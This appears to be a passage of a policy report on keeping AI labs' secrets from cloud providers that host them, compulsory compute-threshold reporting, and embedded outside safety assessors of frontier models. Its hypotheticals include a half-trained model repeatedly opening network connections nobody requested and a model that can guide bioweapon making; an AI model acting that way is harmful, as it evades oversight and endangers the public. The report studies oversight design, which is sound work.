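Every information barrier inside a company has someone above it who oversees both sides. At Google, the heads of Google Cloud and Google DeepMind both report to Sundar Pichai, who can hardly approve tens of billions of dollars of data centres without knowing who wants them.

Northrop's order addresses this problem. It lets a committee called the Management Oversight Group receive other missile companies' confidential information, but Northrop's chief legal officer must review the information first, and the Pentagon's compliance officer can inspect it. The group may not use the information to help Northrop's own bids, and may never see a competitor's overall price or bidding strategy. Boeing asked the FTC to keep the group's members away from Northrop's bids altogether and to have the compliance officer see all the information first. The FTC (2018) refused,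 saying the existing safeguards should prevent misuse without "burdensome and unnecessary scrutiny".

Boeing's argument was stronger, at least in principle. A manager who reads a competitor's plans and then approves her own company's bid may sincerely try to ignore what she read, but no one, including her, can check whether she succeeded. The ban on seeing prices and strategy is the more reliable part of the order because it keeps the most damaging facts from her. A compute provider could do the same by telling its chief executive the total chip demand and expected profit, but not any lab's name or schedule. With so few large customers, he might still be able to identify individual labs.

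Staff can also carry secrets across a barrier when they change jobs. Broadcom's 12-month wait would probably work better for AI than it did for switches, because AI secrets lose their value faster. A year-old release date is worthless, and other labs may have found last year's training trick themselves. But the wait would be harder to enforce, because AI engineers are scarce. A provider with an engineer who can fix a failing training run on 50,000 chips will want her to work on its own model too. Partnerships that embed engineers at a lab make this worse, since they are partly meant to bring knowledge back to the provider.

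Some knowledge also outlasts any waiting period. If an engineer remembers that one of Tern's ideas failed, and Northmoor's developers later avoid the same idea, no log or email will show that they had help.

People can't unlearn confidential information, so it matters a great deal how many of them learn it. Suppose 200 people at Northmoor know something valuable about Tern, and each independently has a 0.5% chance per year of letting it slip to the model division. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63%. With 20 people it is just under 10%. Reducing the number of people with access may protect a lab better than anything else in the contract.

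Outside monitors can check the list, the logs and the separate offices, and one would have had a good chance of finding Amazon's 4,700 excess permissions. Their presence probably also makes managers more careful. But monitors can't hear most conversations, so they would have almost no chance of noticing the engineer who quietly avoids a dead end.

### Structural separation

An information barrier tries to remove a company's opportunity to exploit its customers, but leaves the motive in place. Structural separation removes the motive by keeping the compute business and the model-building business in different companies. For example, governments could forbid large compute providers from building frontier models or owning shares in labs that do.

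Critics of firewalls have long preferred blocking the deals themselves. The Office of Senator Warren (2021) sent regulators a letter that cited the Northrop purchase and raised the option of not allowing such deals. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has called remedies that regulate a company's behaviour "often difficult or impossible for the Commission to enforce effectively". Northrop then quoted him in its petition to end the firewall. The difficulty of enforcing a firewall could be a reason to block the deal or to drop the firewall, and it isn't enough alone to decide between them.

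Separation would have large drawbacks. Google improves its TPUs partly by training Gemini on them, and two separate companies would have to negotiate decisions that one company can make alone. The FTC accepted a version of this argument when it declined to make Northrop charge itself the same fees as its competitors, because doing so might eliminate some of the merger's efficiencies. Labs would also lose funding. Amazon and Google have together put about $51 billion into Anthropic. If Google had to choose between Gemini and its cloud business, customers could end up with one fewer frontier model or one fewer big chip supplier.

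Separating compute providers from AI labs would also not prevent every leak. Oracle has no frontier model, but a salesman at a company like Oracle could still tell one lab what another had ordered.

Each form of separation would also weaken a useful incentive. A provider without a model division would lose its commercial motive to report a competitor, and one without shares in a lab would have slightly less reason to avoid copying the lab's methods.

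Breaking up the cloud companies to protect labs' secrets would currently be hard to justify, because no public record shows a provider misusing those secrets. But the lack of a record is limited reassurance, given how long Amazon's audit stayed hidden. A firewall order like Broadcom's, extended to usage data and capacity plans and checked by an outside monitor, would cost far less and would produce some of the missing evidence. If the monitor kept finding breaches, the argument for a breakup would become much stronger. Separation is easier to justify for new deals, because blocking a purchase before it happens, as the FTC tried to do with Arm, is much easier than taking apart contracts that run to 2036.

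### Secrecy and the recognition of danger

Suppose Northmoor follows this advice and builds an excellent barrier. One of its support engineers, investigating a slow network, notices that Tern's half-trained model keeps trying to open connections that nobody requested. She doesn't know much about how models behave. A researcher in Northmoor's model division has seen the same pattern in his own model and spent a month working out what it meant. He could tell her in five minutes whether to worry, but the barrier prevents her from asking him.

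The engineer could ask without naming Tern. But the question would still reveal that some lab's model is behaving this way, and the researcher could probably guess which lab.

A contract could stop her from acting even if she already understood the danger. Broadcom's contract let it use Cisco's information only to design, make and sell Cisco's chips. The same wording in a cloud contract would let her use what she saw only to fix the network, unless the contract or a law made an exception for safety. Stronger technology would restrict her further. If Tern held its own keys and trained inside protected hardware, she might see only that the network was slow.

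Northmoor could put a few safety specialists inside the barrier, allow them to see customers' information, and ban them from working on Northmoor's own models. This is probably the best arrangement available within one company. However, people learn to recognise dangerous behaviour in the newest models mainly by working on those models. After two years behind the barrier, the specialists would know less than the researcher upstairs, and if they went back to his team to catch up, they would take Tern's secrets with them. Tern would also have to trust Northmoor's word that the ban was real. It might be more willing to show its results to someone with the same skills who had never worked for a competitor and had no model to improve.

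## Reporting arrangements that do not rely on the provider's goodwill

Northmoor's support engineer can't interpret what she sees, and her employer may lose money if she reports it. A government that wants to learn about dangerous training runs can try to change Northmoor's incentives, but it can also leave Northmoor fewer decisions to make. Current rules barely regulate a provider's dealings with domestic customers, so most of the arrangements below would need new laws.

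### Automatic reports above a fixed amount of computation

A law could require providers to report every customer that rents more than a set amount of computation, even if nothing looks wrong. Providers would then have no discretion over which of these customers to report.

The trigger should be a number that already appears on the bill. At 40% utilisation an H100 performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so $10^{26}$ operations take

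$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

The law would fix the utilisation figure so that providers could not argue about it case by case. The authority would publish equivalents for other chips.

When a customer booked capacity, Northmoor's billing software would add the booking to the customer's use over the past year. If the total passed 69 million chip-hours, the software would send the authority the customer's name, the number and location of the chips, and the dates. Tern's booking of 50,000 chips for 100 days comes to 120 million chip-hours, so the report would go out before the run began. If the software counted only completed computation, it would not send the report until day 58.

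These reports would be useful in large part because they would accuse nobody. If Northmoor voluntarily warns about Tern, investors learn that Tern may be dangerous, but they learn nothing from a form that is filed for every large customer. The form therefore should not lower Tern's value or give Tern a reason to leave. A provider that competes with its customer would also gain nothing from filing it.

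The scheme would take little work, because providers already keep the records and few customers are this large. But the authority would learn only that Tern was using a lot of compute. Chip-hours include inference, so a lab with a popular product would pass the threshold constantly, and the authority would have to ask what the hours were for. A lab could also split a training run among several providers. To catch that, the authority would have to collect reports of smaller bookings too and add up each lab's total.

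### Separate reports from the lab and the provider

Northmoor could still alter its records or fail to send them. If Tern had to file its own report directly with the authority, the authority would see that a form was missing if either company failed to report.

Both companies should report chip-hours instead of estimated operations. If Tern declared $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations for a run that Northmoor put at $1.7 \times 10^{26}$, Tern could explain the whole gap by claiming that its chips ran at 21% utilisation. If both companies counted chip-hours honestly for the same booking, their totals should be almost identical.

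This means neither company can safely hide a run alone, but it doesn't remove the temptation to collude. If each company had a 20% chance of hiding a run and they decided independently, both would hide it 4% of the time. If Northmoor went along half the time with a lab that wanted to hide a run, both would hide it 10% of the time. A third record would help, preferably from a company with no stake in either. The electricity supplier is a good candidate because 50,000 H100s draw about 35 megawatts at full load, excluding cooling and other equipment. Chip sellers' delivery records would also help, although Nvidia owns shares in several labs.

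### A compliance unit that reports to an authority

Neither form would include the unexplained network connections that Northmoor's engineer noticed. She needs to be able to report them to someone other than an account manager whose bonus depends on Tern.

Northmoor could house a compliance unit whose head only the authority could appoint or dismiss. The engineer would send her concern to the unit, whose staff would question her and examine whatever was visible despite the lab's encryption. They would have two days to forward anything credible to the authority, and could not discuss it with Northmoor's executives or model developers. They would receive fixed salaries, funded by a levy on all large providers, and no Northmoor shares. As in the Gujarat audit reform, someone would also have to check their work. The authority could do this by planting staged problems in the support queue and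 seeing which ones were reported back to it.

Twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is very little for Northmoor. It would be harder to keep them skilled without sending them to work on Northmoor's own models. Regular placements at a government testing institute might keep their skills current. The specialists would take Tern's secrets with them, but to a place that builds no competing model.

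The unit lets the engineer report to the authority without going through the provider's managers, but it can't do much if she never notices anything to report.

### Scaled penalties and protection for honest reports

No court is likely to impose the $150 billion fine that the earlier example called for, but with automatic paired reports, a much smaller fine would be enough. If a routine report took 0.1% off Tern's value, Northmoor's 14% stake would lose about $135 million. If mismatched forms exposed a failure to report nine times in ten, a $150 million fine would remove the financial incentive to stay silent. A fine set at 1% of the stake's value would be $1.35 billion, nine times as much.

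The law should reserve billion-dollar fines for omitting or misstating facts. If Northmoor could also be fined that much for failing to recognise a danger, it would protect itself by reporting every odd log entry, and the authority would receive more reports than it could review.

Those who report honestly also need protection. A law could void any contract term that forbids reporting to the authority, and bar a lab from suing or cancelling a contract over a report. Anyone who knowingly filed a false report would lose this protection. Employees need the same protection from their own company. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that recent firings at OpenAI exposed the risks of relying on AI companies to police themselves. No law can stop Tern from quietly choosing another provider next time, but Tern would gain little by moving if every provider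 had the same duty to report.

### Disclosure and limits on equity

An authority needs to know what Northmoor owns to interpret a warning from it, or the lack of one. Disclosure takes almost no effort and should include non-voting shares and convertible notes. But it only helps the authority discount what Northmoor tells it, and doesn't change Northmoor's motive.

Capping the share of a customer that a provider with reporting duties can own would reduce its motive to stay silent. With a 5% cap, the loss on Northmoor's shares from reporting Tern would fall from $13.5 billion to $4.8 billion, though Northmoor would still lose the rent. Amazon and Google would have to sell nearly $200 billion of Anthropic shares, at the offering price, to get down to 5% each, which would hurt Anthropic's other shareholders too. Capping only new investments would be less disruptive, but it would still seriously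 affect a lab like SSI that has no revenue.

A cap on shareholdings matters less once reports are automatic, because shares can no longer bias the decision to report. It is more useful for decisions that people still make, such as whether to investigate an engineer's concern. A government could let large investors keep their shares on condition that an outside firm staffed their compliance units, which would be a much milder measure than structural separation.

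### Outside assessors placed inside labs

A provider's records cannot show what a model is able to do. Someone has to test the model, and waiting until it is finished may be too late. The safety lab Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

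In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside assessors roughly the same access as employees. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Сизов (2026) relays the company's other terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

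METR had criticised Anthropic before getting this access. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from one set of models was very low but called Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate, and noted that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that review, a broader power than the October terms give it.

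OpenAI has narrower arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI says the access depends on the assessment and can include source code, training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within it.

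Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. They cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can disclose the refusal.

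Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff get access to a handful of models and selected internal tests for six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce wrote that the access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

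Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

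The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most for a lab without products. All of its models are internal, so an assessor working under Transluce's terms could not publish any results. Publication is also a slow way to report a danger. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Delaying publication is sensible for a security flaw, but the assessor should report the finding to an authority at once.

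### Who pays the assessors and who can end their access

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. Yet it pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI arm Faculty, as a contractor and concedes that evaluation should not work this way, according to an earlier Next Web story linked in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to a lab also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

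The labs can also end the access. OpenAI's first agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce expire within months. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. The terms Anthropic published a month later don't answer this objection. Anthropic has pledged in a White House accord to work with outside evaluators, so ending METR's access outright would be embarrassing, but the company could let an agreement lapse and choose a gentler assessor without embarrassment.

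Gyges also points to METR's social ties with lab staff, which METR disclosed. The worry is fair, though METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that these ties haven't silenced it.

SSI appears not to have announced a comparable arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but SSI did not. Nvidia's researchers may have seen more of SSI's work than any independent assessor has.

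### A lab with no products

Plover is a hypothetical lab with no products or revenue. Northmoor hosts its chips, owns 10% of the lab and trains a competing model. Plover books 50,000 H100s for 100 days. By day 40, its partly trained model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Plover's leaders know this but decide to finish the run and fix the problem afterwards.

| Arrangements in force | What the authority knows on day 45 |
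|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Automatic report from Northmoor | Plover is using 50,000 chips |
| Automatic reports from both companies | The same, with a check on the numbers |
| Both reports and a compliance unit | The same, plus anything odd that an engineer noticed and passed on |
| Both reports and an assessor whom Plover may refuse | Plover is using 50,000 chips and has no assessor |
| Both reports and a compulsory assessor with a duty to report | The model can help to make a biological weapon, if the tests detect it |

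The last combination would work like this:

1. Plover's booking triggers both reports before the run starts.
2. The authority picks an assessor from an approved pool and pays it from the levy. Plover can object to a particular assessor for a stated conflict of interest, but it can't refuse to have one or end the access during the run.
3. The assessor tests a checkpoint after every $10^{25}$ operations, or about every six days.
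4. The test on day 41 finds the weapons ability, and the assessor must tell Plover and the authority the same day.
5. The authority sends a second team to repeat the test and decides whether to order a pause.

Northmoor only has to send a form. It doesn't have to recognise the danger or choose between protecting its shares and protecting the public, and it never sees the test result, which would be valuable to its own model developers. The compliance unit is still worth having, because the model might do something alarming between tests. Either company would be penalised for falsifying its form.

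The assessor's test for dangerous models is the weakest step. Suppose the authority learned of 98% of large training runs, and the assessor recognised 70% of the dangerous models and reported 95% of those it recognised. The authority would then hear about 65% of dangerous models. Perfect reporting at the other two steps would raise this only to 70%, while an assessor that recognised 90% of dangerous models would raise it to 84%.

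Those detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her warning applies more to loss of control than to Plover's weapons ability, which an assessor can test by asking the model for help. It supports funding better tests and publishing the evidence, but it is a weak reason to keep assessors out, since they can hardly improve their methods without seeing the models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stressed expertise and repeatable tests alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

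A finding also has to lead to action. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the results carry little weight in development decisions. Plover's leaders already knew what the assessor would find, so telling them would change nothing. The authority needs the legal power to stop the run.

Plover could still escape by training abroad, or by finding a method that needs far less computation than the threshold.

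### Secrecy, cost, government misuse and false alarms

Labs have good reason to fear that assessors will carry secrets to competitors. Stan reports that proposals under discussion include having lab staff watch assessors and banning assessors from working at two labs at once. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban on whole organisations would force it to drop one. Banning individuals from moving between labs for a year would protect most secrets with less disruption. Using an assessor also helps protect secrets from the provider, which no longer has a safety reason to see inside the model once the assessor examines it, so the lab can encrypt everything.

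Paying assessors would cost little compared with Plover's run, which would cost $240 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Six assessors, the size of both METR's Anthropic team and Apollo's OpenAI team, would cost under $1 million for the 100 days if each earned $500,000 a year. The main constraint is finding experienced people, because most of those who can do this work have jobs at labs.

Government misuse of the reports is harder to dismiss. An authority that knew every lab's training schedule could pass it to a favoured company or use it to put political pressure on a lab. A government that wanted a powerful model for its military might also receive Plover's test result and let the run continue. The law could limit the reports to safety uses, require the authority to delete them after a few years, and let labs challenge orders in court. A second body, such as a legislative committee,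 could also receive the most serious findings so that one agency could not suppress them. These safeguards depend on the government obeying its own law, which is a strong reason to keep the automatic forms short and limit the information an agency could misuse.

An assessor will also raise false alarms. If two of 100 large runs were dangerous, and an assessor recognised 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, the authority would get about six alarms, fewer than one in four of them correct. It should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to test the model again, in confidence, and not as proof. If it paused Plover's run for three days while a second team worked, the idle chips would cost $7.2 million, or 3% of the price of the run. The second team would need different tests, because repeating a flawed one would probably produce the same mistake.
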